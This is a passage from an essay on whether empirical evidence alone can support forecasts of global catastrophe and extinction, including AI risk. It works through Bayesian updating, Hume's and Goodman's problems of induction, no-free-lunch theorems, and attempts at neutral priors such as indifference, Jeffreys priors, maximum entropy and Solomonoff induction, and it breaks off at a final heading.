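# Can empirical evidence support catastrophic-risk forecasts without substantive prior assumptions?

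## What the question asks

Catastrophic-risk forecasting tries to estimate the probability of events that would severely harm humanity as a whole. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* lists the commonly cited risks: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, and threats from emerging technologies. It also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk.

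In the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October 2022, specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the chance of global disasters by 2100. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put catastrophe at 20% and human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Nobody has ever observed a human extinction, so the question is whether evidence alone can support such figures or whether each of them also depends on assumptions that did not come from data.

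"Catastrophe" needs a definition first, because usage varies. The U.S. Code refers broadly to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and the review article *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition. "Existential risk" in the U.S. Code means the risk of human extinction, but philosophers usually also count the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects simply equating existential catastrophe with extinction, partly because humanity will eventually die out whatever happens.

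From here on, "catastrophe" means an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, with extinction as the extreme case. The threshold comes from the tournament. This definition excludes slow declines and permanent tyrannies, which is a real limitation, but a person could in principle establish whether an event met it. Forecasts of existential catastrophe are identified by that term.

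### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Let H be a hypothesis, such as that a certain new technology will cause a catastrophe before 2100, and let E be a piece of evidence, meaning an observation that everyone in the discussion accepts. The prior is the probability someone gives to H before taking E into account, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. That posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence, so a prior can already be based on many observations.

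The likelihood is the probability of E if H is true. In everyday speech "likelihood" simply means probability, and people easily confuse it with the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American mortality figures. About 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, which is the likelihood of old age given death. Only about 8% of Americans aged 75 or older died that year, which is the probability of death given old age.

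The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of E under H divided by its likelihood under a rival hypothesis, here that the technology will cause no catastrophe. A ratio of 3 means that the observation is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. A ratio of 1 means that the observation supports neither hypothesis over the other.

Bayes' theorem ties these together, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The theorem then reads:

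posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, in symbols,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Suppose Ada gives the technology a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and Ben gives it 20%. They see the same evidence and agree that its likelihood ratio is 3.

| | Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
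| Ben | 20% | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

To get from odds back to a probability, divide the first number by the sum of the two, so Ben's 3 to 4 becomes 3/7. (The tutorial *Introduction to Bayes’ rule* takes the same step with the same odds, for a patient who may or may not be sick.)

Ada and Ben saw the same evidence, agreed on how strong it was and updated correctly, yet the gap between their probabilities grew from 19 percentage points to 40. Ben's odds are still about 25 times Ada's, because a shared likelihood ratio multiplies both people's odds by the same number. If shared evidence keeps accumulating in one direction, it can eventually bring their probabilities close together, which statisticians call the washing out of the prior, but a single observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 is far too weak to do this.

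Real gaps can be wider. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* studied 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would move the sceptics to about 0.36%. Moving them to the concerned group's 20% would take a ratio of roughly 208.

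### Where the likelihoods come from

So far Ada and Ben have agreed about the 3. Sometimes the priors are the subjective part of the calculation and the likelihoods are the objective part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with different priors can still agree on a likelihood if they know an objective chance, or a frequency, or that the hypothesis logically entails the observation.

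A medical screening test meets this condition. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), 0.5% of people have the disease, and the test is positive for 99% of those who have it and 2% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is about 50, and the posterior odds of disease are about 1 to 4. A real clinic could obtain every number in this calculation by counting patients.

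"This technology will cause a catastrophe before 2100" is a different sort of hypothesis. Let the evidence be a run of minor accidents in the technology's first ten years. How probable is such a run if a catastrophe is coming in 2080? The hypothesis leaves this open. The catastrophe might arrive at the end of a long deterioration with plenty of warnings, or it might arrive suddenly after decades of smooth operation. The likelihood is therefore an average over the possible routes, weighted by how probable each route is:

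P(E | H) = P(E | gradual) × P(gradual | H) + P(E | sudden) × P(sudden | H)

Suppose Ada and Ben agree on how probable the accidents are: 90% if catastrophe is coming by the gradual route, 6% if it is coming by the sudden route, and 16% if no catastrophe is coming. Ben thinks the two routes are equally probable, so his likelihood is 48%, and dividing that by 16% gives the ratio of 3. Ada thinks nine catastrophes in ten would come suddenly, so her likelihood is 14.4% and her ratio is 0.9. The same accidents therefore raise Ben's probability of catastrophe from 20% to 43% and lower Ada's from 1% to 0.9%. Their probabilities move in opposite directions only because they weight the two routes differently. Neither of them got those weights from the accidents, so the weights are also priors, about how a catastrophe would come rather than whether one will.

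The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes the general difficulty. Evidence bears on a hypothesis only with the help of auxiliary claims, such as a claim about how a given disease affects a blood count. And only in very rare cases can anyone calculate how probable an observation would be if every theory formulated so far were false. A forecaster who compares how probable the evidence is given catastrophe and given no catastrophe has this problem with both estimates, because each outcome covers an enormous variety of futures.

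Likelihoods are still not arbitrary. According to the same encyclopedia entry, even vague hypotheses may permit upper and lower bounds on the likelihood ratio. If Ada and Ben both considered a wide range of routes and always got ratios between 2 and 10, they would at least agree that the accidents should raise their estimates of the risk.

### Why catastrophes are a hard case

Ordinary forecasters overcome many of these difficulties by making many forecasts and checking the results. A meteorologist who gives a 20% chance of rain on several hundred days can check whether it rained on about a fifth of them. If it did, few people will question her assumptions.

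There is almost nothing comparable to count for catastrophes. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people over a few decades, so it is unclear whether any event in recorded history killed 10% within five years.

A longer record would also be hard to use. Past frequencies are a guide to the future when the conditions that produced them persist, but several of the dangers on the U.S. Code's list depend on recent inventions. For example, a record of several centuries without nuclear war would mostly cover years before nuclear weapons existed.

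Checking the forecast afterwards is no easier. If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. A lesser catastrophe would leave survivors, but each forecast gets only one outcome, perhaps decades away, and that outcome may be only weak evidence. Ada gives a 99% probability to reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, and Ben gives 80%. If that happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of Ada's forecast will be about 1.24, which gives Ben little reason to change his mind.

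### What consistency permits

Formal constraints are rules of consistency that favour no particular forecast about the world, so they cannot narrow the options on their own when data are scarce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two such rules that most Bayesians (those who treat degrees of belief as probabilities) accept. First, degrees of belief must behave like probabilities, so none is negative and those for a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1. Second, a person who learns evidence E must drop every possibility that E excludes and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

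Someone whose confidence levels break these rules can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so this person spends $105 to get $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

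The rules also exclude a few forecasts about catastrophe. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster can't consider extinction more probable than catastrophe. The tournament's specialists (20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction) and its superforecasters (9% and 1%) both meet this requirement, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either pair of forecasts.

A person can reach any posterior probability of catastrophe after seeing evidence E by starting from a suitable consistent prior. There are four combinations of E or not-E with catastrophe or no catastrophe, and any way of spreading 100 points of probability over them is consistent. The posterior after seeing E depends only on the two combinations that include E. If "E and catastrophe" has 2 points and "E and no catastrophe" has 48, the posterior is 2/50, or 4%. If those two numbers are swapped, it is 96%.

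The basic rules allow even a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. The analysis *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts 7 forecasts out of 163 in the tournament that gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. Its author excludes them from the aggregates as nonsensical. Some Bayesians would add a rule against complete certainty on matters of fact, which would exclude zero but still allow one in a trillion.

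Repeated observations do not settle a forecast either if the only requirement is consistency. In the encyclopedia's example, a naturalist has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Some consistent priors make her more confident that the next one will be black, and others make her less confident. This is a special case of the general result that data alone favour no prediction over its rivals. Similarly, after a century without a catastrophe, two people can change their forecasts for the next year in opposite directions and both be consistent. One lowers her forecast because the danger looks small, and the other raises his because he thinks that pressure has been building up, as it does along a geological fault.

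A substantive assumption separates these two. Such an assumption claims that some ways the world could be are more probable than others, and it follows from neither logic nor the data in hand. Examples are "The yearly risk stays roughly constant" and Ada's view that most catastrophes would come suddenly.

Calling something an assumption does not discredit it. Some Bayesians compare priors to the premises of a deductive argument, which logic does not choose. People can still ask whether a premise is true, even though this view raises the worry that any prior is acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic, a prior may reflect broadly empirical facts, such as how common a disorder is among patients of a certain kind, or whether a proposed mechanism is reasonable. Even if every forecast needs some substantive assumption, it doesn't follow that all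 assumptions are equally good.

### Three readings of the question

Whether evidence can support a forecast "without substantive prior assumptions" depends on which assumptions are ruled out, and people who argue about the question often rule out different ones.

On the strict reading, the question excludes all substantive prior assumptions, so a forecaster may use only the data and the formal constraints. The exercise with the 100 points suggests that the answer is then no. But it suggests the same for every forecast, including the forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow, so this reading gives a critic no objection that applies only to forecasts of catastrophe.

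A more forgiving reading excludes only assumptions that lack empirical support of their own. The standard example is asteroid impacts, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. They use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. The extrapolation is an assumption, but observations support it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI offers nothing similar, because the unknowns there concern technological progress and governance. So the answer may be yes for some dangers and no for others. A critic can still demand evidence for that support, and repeating the demand indefinitely leads back to the strict reading.

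The question may instead be about assumptions that the parties to a dispute reject. This is closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor want for public policy. In their view, every method of persuading a sceptic requires both sides to agree on some basic assumptions about the world that neither can prove, and a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But under this reading, a forecast built on a hunch that Ada and Ben share would pass even if the hunch had no evidence behind it, and one built on a well-supported assumption would fail if Ben simply refused to accept it. The word "reasonable" is meant to prevent the second result, but then somebody has to decide when a refusal is reasonable, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking what evidence supports the assumption.

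Empirical evidence probably can't support a forecast of an asteroid impact if no assumptions are allowed. It plausibly can if backed assumptions are allowed, and nearly everyone would say it can if shared ones are allowed. For advanced AI, the answer is also probably no without any assumptions, but people disagree about the other two cases.

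## Why data alone favour no prediction

Two people can look back on the same catastrophe-free century and revise their forecasts in opposite directions without either being inconsistent. The reason applies to every prediction from experience, and the argument for it has three premises.

1. Past observations are logically compatible with every continuation. A hundred quiet years can come before another quiet year or before a disaster, and neither sequence contains a contradiction.
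2. Anyone who prefers one continuation therefore needs a ground for it beyond the observations, such as "the yearly risk stays roughly constant".
3. If they defend that ground by saying that it has worked in the past, they are citing one more past observation. By the first premise, this is compatible with the ground failing next time.

Observations therefore favour no prediction until someone adds an assumption. This also applies to forecasts stated as probabilities. Someone who gives another quiet year a probability of 99% gives that outcome 99 times the weight of the alternative. Both outcomes would follow the same hundred quiet years, so the weights must come from something other than those observations.

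### Hume's circle

The best-known version comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. His *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, reaches conclusions that nobody can deny without contradiction. Reasoning about matters of fact relies on experience. Hume then asks whether either kind can show that the future will resemble the past.

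Hume argued that logic alone can't show that the future will resemble the past, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. We all suppose that "The sun will not rise tomorrow" is false, but it makes perfect sense. Experience can't show that the future will resemble the past either, because every argument from experience already assumes it. Using such an argument to establish that assumption is, in Hume's words, "going in a circle". In his example, someone who knows that yesterday's loaf of bread nourished her can conclude something about tomorrow's loaf only if she also assumes that things which look alike will go on having similar effects.

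Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that we can suppose without contradiction that predictions from experience are *unlikely* to succeed. This is stronger than the claim that predictions sometimes fail, and it is the version that matters for risk forecasts, which are claims about what is likely.

Hume expected the reply that nobody, himself included, lives as if this were a real worry, and he agreed. He was "quite satisfied" as an agent, but he wanted to know what that satisfaction was based on. So the argument gives nobody a reason to stop eating bread or to ignore asteroid risk.

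### Goodman's "grue"

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even assuming the future will resemble the past yields no prediction, because the future could resemble the past in many incompatible ways.

A thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit two conflicting predictions about an emerald that a miner digs up in 2051. It will be green if emeralds continue to be green, but blue if they continue to be grue.

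Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since "green" can be defined with a date too. He introduced the word "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen". Goodman favoured words like "green" because people have so often used them in predictions. That policy seems sensible, but it also relies on past observations, in this case of how people have used words.

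Forecasters of catastrophe face the same problem in a less contrived form. Suppose a technology has run for thirty years without a serious accident, always below a certain level of power. That record fits "this technology is safe" and "this technology is safe until it reaches that level" equally well. An engineer might have excellent reasons for believing the second claim, but the thirty-year record can't be one of them.

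### Eight histories and 128 rules

Computer scientists have proved mathematical versions of this argument, called no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give one small enough to check by hand.

Suppose someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings. Each bowl is either tasty (T) or not (N), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. Before eating, she guesses which it will be, using only the results from earlier mornings. A prediction rule must give a guess for every possible sequence of earlier results: none on the first morning, T or N on the second, and TT, TN, NT or NN on the third. That makes seven guesses with two options each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules.

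Two of these rules appear below. Both predict T on the first morning. After that, "Repeat" predicts the previous day's outcome and "Reverse" predicts the opposite.

| History | Errors by "Repeat" | Errors by "Reverse" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories and three errors in one history. With three guesses per history, the error rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

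The other 126 rules have the same totals. For any rule, a scorecard can record whether each day's guess was right or wrong. There are eight possible scorecards, from right-right-right to wrong-wrong-wrong. The history can be worked out from the rule and the scorecard. The rule's first guess, together with "right" or "wrong", gives the first breakfast, which fixes the guess for the second day, and so on. Two different histories therefore can't produce the same scorecard, so each of the eight scorecards occurs in exactly one of the eight histories. This means that every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one.

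If every history gets the same weight, the average error of every rule is exactly 1/2, the same as tossing a coin. T could just as well stand for a decade without a catastrophe, and N for a decade with one.

Guesses in the form of probabilities have the same average error if we measure error as the distance between the forecast and the outcome. (A forecast of 80% for T has an error of 0.2 if the oatmeal is tasty and 0.8 if it isn't.) If we square the distances, as people often do when scoring forecasters, the rules are no longer all equal. But the best rule is then to say 50% every morning regardless of what has happened, so squaring doesn't favour learning from experience either.

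### Nineteen inputs and nineteen outputs

The oatmeal count covers whole histories, but Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a learner who already has some data. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. The learner knows that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and has to predict what it returns for 0.

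Each of the 16 remaining inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. If we fix the output for 0, 15 inputs remain free, which leaves 19¹⁵ functions whichever value we choose. The functions that fit the data are therefore divided equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0. A learner who began by giving every function equal probability would still have a 1 in 19 chance of guessing that output, the same as before she saw any data.

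Most people would say 0 anyway, because the function seems to return whatever goes in. Call that f₁(x) = x. A rival that fits equally well is

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

in an arithmetic that returns to 0 after 18, like a clock with 19 hours. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so f₂ agrees with f₁. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 on this clock.

Family size does not by itself favour f₁ over f₂. A large family will often contain a function that fits three points by luck, so a statistician might prefer f₁ because this arithmetic has only 361 straight lines, against 130,321 functions with powers of x up to the cube. However, f₂ also belongs to a family of 361, the functions that start with x³ − 4x² and differ only in their last two terms. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built this family after seeing the data, but they ask what makes it look tailored when the straight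 lines do not, apart from a preference for straight lines.

The fact that people had straight lines in mind before the data arrived is a reason to prefer them only if the patterns people think of first tend to be the true ones, and the three observations can't establish that.

In machine learning, an "inductive bias" is whatever leads a learning method to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. The preference for f₁ is an inductive bias, though it may be a very good one.

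### Learning which assumptions to trust

The third premise is meant to rule out choosing a bias from experience, for example by favouring straight lines because they have worked well on many earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of this premise.

A learner might face a long series of problems like the last one, and even be shown the whole function after each. If we number the 19¹⁹ possible functions, the series is itself a function, which takes a problem's position and returns the number of the function behind it. The earlier counting argument therefore applies again. Even if the first ten functions were all f(x) = x, each of the 19¹⁹ functions would come eleventh in equally many of the possible continuations.

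Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test the possible objection that billions of years of natural selection have tuned our habits of prediction to the world. The model starts with an infinite population of creatures, each born with one fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Each day has one input, and only the creatures whose function returns that same number survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

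If the original population contained every function in equal proportions, one creature in 19 survives each day, so only one in 6,859 is left after three days. All the survivors have a perfect record, but when a new input arrives on the fourth day, again only one in 19 gets it right. Selection has removed the creatures that were wrong about 4, 8 and 11 without improving the survivors' chances on anything else. This is the same arithmetic as in Bayes' theorem, with the original population as the prior and the survivors as the posterior.

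Real organisms did adapt, of course. Ebtekar and colleagues think this is because the starting population was never uniform: simple chemical machinery produces some functions much more often than others. If so, evolution refined a bias that physics and chemistry had supplied. (Their own choice of bias is a form of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter computer programs.)

The same point applies to people with good track records. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design a method for every problem they meet. Smith's methods have usually done better. One observer predicts that Smith will stay ahead, and another that Jones will overtake him because Jones has been behind. Wolpert finds that as many possible worlds favour the second observer as the first. Almost everyone would bet on Smith,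 and I see no reason to call them wrong, but they are assuming that whatever made Smith better will persist.

A committee would gain nothing by adopting a formal procedure for choosing its assumptions, because somebody would still have to choose the procedure. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) notes that the same is true of a procedure for choosing procedures.

### Does the count assume its own conclusion?

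All these counts give every possibility the same weight, and critics have attacked them for it. In the oatmeal example, each history has a weight of 1/8. Suppose the first two bowls were tasty. The remaining histories, TTT and TTN, have equal weight, so the chance of a third tasty bowl is 50%. It would also be 50% after any other start, or after a thousand tasty bowls in a longer example. Someone who adopts equal weights has decided in advance that no amount of experience will change her mind about the next bowl. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the uniform average amounts to an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, all methods of learning do equally well.

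Giving equal weight to every possible sequence of tasty and not-tasty bowls is a stronger assumption than it looks. Over a hundred mornings, it implies a probability of about 99.8% that between 35 and 65 of the bowls will be tasty. A person who knew nothing about oatmeal would have no grounds for such confidence.

Changing the weights also breaks the tie between the rules. If TTT and NNN each have a weight of 1/4 and the other six histories have 1/12 each, the average error of "Repeat" falls to 39% and that of "Reverse" rises to 61%.

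Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and never recommended it as a description of the world. He also says, correctly, that the real distribution has to be uneven in the right direction to favour a particular method. If the extra weight goes to TNT and NTN instead, the two error rates swap, and "Reverse" becomes the better rule. Wolpert adds that if we average over all the possible ways of distributing the weights, every method comes out equal again.

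This last step is much weaker. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the original worry now applies to the distributions themselves, since Wolpert needs a reason for treating them all alike. His own proof supports their objection, because by symmetry the average of all the distributions gives every possibility the same weight, which is the uniform average again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also complain that Wolpert's critics have let him shift the burden of proof. The critics get stuck trying to show that the world is not uniform, when they could have asked Wolpert to justify his own assumption.

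*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the world is "massively structured" and that the no-free-lunch theorems ignore this. It is hard to dispute that the world has been structured so far, and this is a good practical reason not to forecast with equal weights. But it does not answer Hume, because everything we know about the world's structure comes from the past.

### What is left of the argument

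We can show without using any weights that every oatmeal rule is wrong every time on some history, namely the one in which each breakfast is the opposite of what the rule guesses. Another of the 128 rules gets that same history completely right. For "Repeat", the history is NTN, which a rule that guesses N, then T, then N predicts perfectly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the general claim that for any method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. They note that this is false for some artificial problems but true for most standard ones.

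Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this kind for endless sequences of 0s and 1s. He counts a method as successful on a sequence if, from some point onwards, it predicts every digit correctly. Any method succeeds on only a countable set of sequences, one that could be written as a numbered list, and fails on an uncountable set, which is too large to list this way. This comparison involves no averaging, so the objection to equal weights does not apply.

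Some prediction methods are still better than others. A rule that always guesses 1 succeeds only on sequences that eventually settle into 1s. "Repeat" succeeds on all of those and also on sequences that settle into 0s, so it has a wider range, whichever sequences are common. Belot quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that for every learning machine, somebody could build another that learns everything the first one can and more, so no machine is best.

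This advantage is of little use to a forecaster of catastrophes. A method can succeed in Belot's sense after a million errors, as long as the errors eventually stop. Someone who wants the probability of a disaster before 2100 needs a method that is reliable now.

The dispute over equal justification extends to cross-validation, which researchers often use to choose between methods. They hide part of the data and pick the method that predicts it best. "Anti-cross-validation" would pick the method that predicts it worst. Wolpert argues that nobody can justify cross-validation over anti-cross-validation without an assumption about the world, although he finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the latter. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that data alone can't decide between the two procedures. But they deny that this makes the procedures equally justified, because a researcher who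 states her assumptions openly can prove that cross-validation does well relative to those assumptions.

So a forecaster can't avoid having some inductive bias, but it doesn't follow that her bias is no better than its opposite. A critic could conclude that only by weighting all possibilities equally, which is itself an assumption and needs as much justification as her assumptions do.

The assumption that an inference needs can be narrow. An astronomer who estimates the frequency of large impacts needs a claim about how impact rates fall as size increases, but she doesn't need a theory about the uniformity of nature in general. Hume thought that every inference from experience depends on a single principle, that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, thinks this is a logical slip. Every inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't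 follow that they all need the same one, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't mean that everyone has the same mother.

Sober's correction replaces Hume's circle with a regress, in which a sceptic can keep demanding evidence for each assumption in turn. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald aren't convinced that this settles the problem, but they agree that the regress looks much more like actual research, where people question particular assumptions and sometimes find evidence about them.

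## Priors meant to be neutral

A forecaster could stop this regress by starting from a prior that makes no claim about the world, since nobody can demand evidence for a claim she hasn't made. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed such priors.

### The principle of indifference

The oldest proposal is the principle of indifference: people should give two possibilities the same probability if they have no reason to think one more probable than the other. It works well for a die. Nobody knows of anything that favours one of the six faces, so each gets 1/6. But a gambler who applies the principle to a die already knows a good deal about it, because it is symmetrical and people have thrown similar dice many times.

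Without such knowledge, the answer depends on how somebody divides up the possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally probable, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. But each face of such a cube has an area of at most a quarter of a square foot, out of a possible one square foot, so if every area is equally probable, the answer is 1/4. If every volume is equally probable, it is 1/8.

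The rate of catastrophes raises the same problem. Suppose a forecaster knows only that catastrophes happen on average between once every ten years and once every 10,000 years. She wants to know the probability that they happen more often than once a century. She gets 90% if she spreads her probability evenly over the yearly rate, from 0.0001 to 0.1, but 0.9% if she spreads it evenly over the average gap between catastrophes, from 10 to 10,000 years.

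Commenters on *i believe some ai doomers are overconfident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ran into this difficulty. One argued that once AI transforms the world we have no basis for predicting what follows, so survival deserves no special status and its chance is 50/50. Another replied that no particular number of survivors deserves special status either. Extinction becomes almost impossible if we spread the probability evenly over every number of survivors from zero to the population of an intergalactic civilisation, or if we give each person an independent 50/50 chance of living.

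Here are the same three divisions for today's population of roughly eight billion. A catastrophe again means that more than 10% of people die.

| What gets equal probability | Chance of extinction | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity survives, or it does not | 50% | At least 50% |
| Every number of survivors from 0 to 8 billion | About 1 in 8 billion | 90% |
| Life or death for each person separately | Practically zero | Practically 100% |

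The divisions that nearly rule out extinction make a catastrophe very probable. The first commenter accepted that the choice of distribution matters and offered some reasons for treating survival as all or nothing: an AI that killed only half of humanity makes little sense, and powerful forces have wiped out whole species before. The commenter also thought that pockets of survivors might make complete extinction unlikely. These are sensible considerations, but they are claims about how AI and extinctions work, so someone who uses them to reach 50% is no longer reasoning from ignorance.

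### Jeffreys priors

The British scientist Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same answer whether the forecaster works with rates or with gaps. It needs a statistical model, which specifies how probable each possible set of data would be for each value of the unknown quantity θ. A Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values of θ where a small change would make a large difference to the data that the model predicts. Formally, it is proportional to the square root of a quantity called the Fisher information:

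prior(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) is the average of [d/dθ log P(data | θ)]²

Switching from θ to another parameter φ for the same quantity multiplies the Fisher information by (dθ/dφ)². Its square root is multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, the same factor that converts a probability density from θ to φ, so a prior proportional to that square root gives the same probabilities with either parameter.

Suppose catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, and the data will be the waiting times between them. The Jeffreys prior is then proportional to 1/rate, or to 1/gap if the forecaster works with the average gap between catastrophes instead. Either way, the forecaster gets a probability of 1/3 that catastrophes happen more often than once a century.

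If the data will instead be the number of catastrophes in a fixed period, the Jeffreys prior becomes proportional to 1/√rate, and the answer rises to 71%. Only the plan for collecting data has changed, and that seems irrelevant to how common catastrophes probably are.

The limits of the range matter too. If the forecaster allows average gaps of up to a million years instead of 10,000, the 1/3 falls to 1/5. She can't drop the limits, because the weights of 1/rate would then add up to infinity. Both models also assume a constant rate, which is one of the substantive assumptions she was trying to avoid. Jeffreys priors are a useful convention because people who share a model can report comparable results, but forecasters still have to choose the model.

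### Maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing, from all the distributions that fit what we know, the one with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The idea is that any less spread-out distribution would assume information the forecaster doesn't have. If she knows only the list of possibilities, the most spread-out distribution gives them all equal probability. This is the principle of indifference again, and the probabilities still depend on which list she starts with.

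Suppose an agency grades each year by its worst disaster, from 0 for nothing serious to 3 for a catastrophe. With no further information, the maximum-entropy method gives each grade a probability of 25%. If the agency knows that the average grade is 0.5, the probability of a catastrophe falls to about 3%. If it also knows that 80% of years have grade 0, that probability rises to about 12%.

Neither fact is directly about catastrophes, yet the second quadruples the forecast. The agency should use everything it knows, as a defender of the method would say, but it must still decide which facts to express as constraints, and the average grade of past years constrains the future only if the future resembles the past. The forecast also depends on the scale, because the average treats a catastrophe as exactly three times as bad as a grade 1 disaster.

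### Simplicity

According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026), the standard Bayesian view is that there is no universal prior. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, is the most ambitious attempt to find one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* presents it as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations with William of Occam's advice to prefer the simplest.

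The method turns observations into a string of 0s and 1s and treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the string. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x, in the formula that *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives, is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with x:

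M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next digit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added at the end.

If two programs fit the observations equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. This seems to settle the earlier case, of a technology that has operated safely for thirty years below a certain level of power, in favor of "safe". "Safe" should need a shorter program than "safe until it reaches that level", because the second program has to specify the level.

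Solomonoff's approach limits how much worse it can do than any predictor it includes. Suppose we score forecasters by log loss, so that someone who gave probability p to what happened loses −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a forecast of 50% and 10 bits for a forecast of 1 in 1,024. Sterkenburg shows that a weighted mixture of predictors loses at most −log₂ w bits more than any member of the mixture, where w is that member's initial weight. If a member has an initial weight of 2^−100, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than that member in total, on any sequence of observations of any length.

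Over a million forecasts, 100 bits is negligible, but a forecast of extinction may get only one test. The mixture could give extinction a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ when the rival was certain of it, and still be within its guarantee if extinction followed.

The method also relies on an assumption about the world. It learns to predict accurately if the observations come from a process that a computer could simulate, and Sterkenburg points out that this restriction is an inductive assumption.

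Nobody can run the method exactly, for a reason that goes back to Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, somebody can write a program that always outputs a digit the predictor didn't favour. The predictor will never learn the resulting sequence, so a predictor that learns every computable sequence can't be computable.

### Simple in which language?

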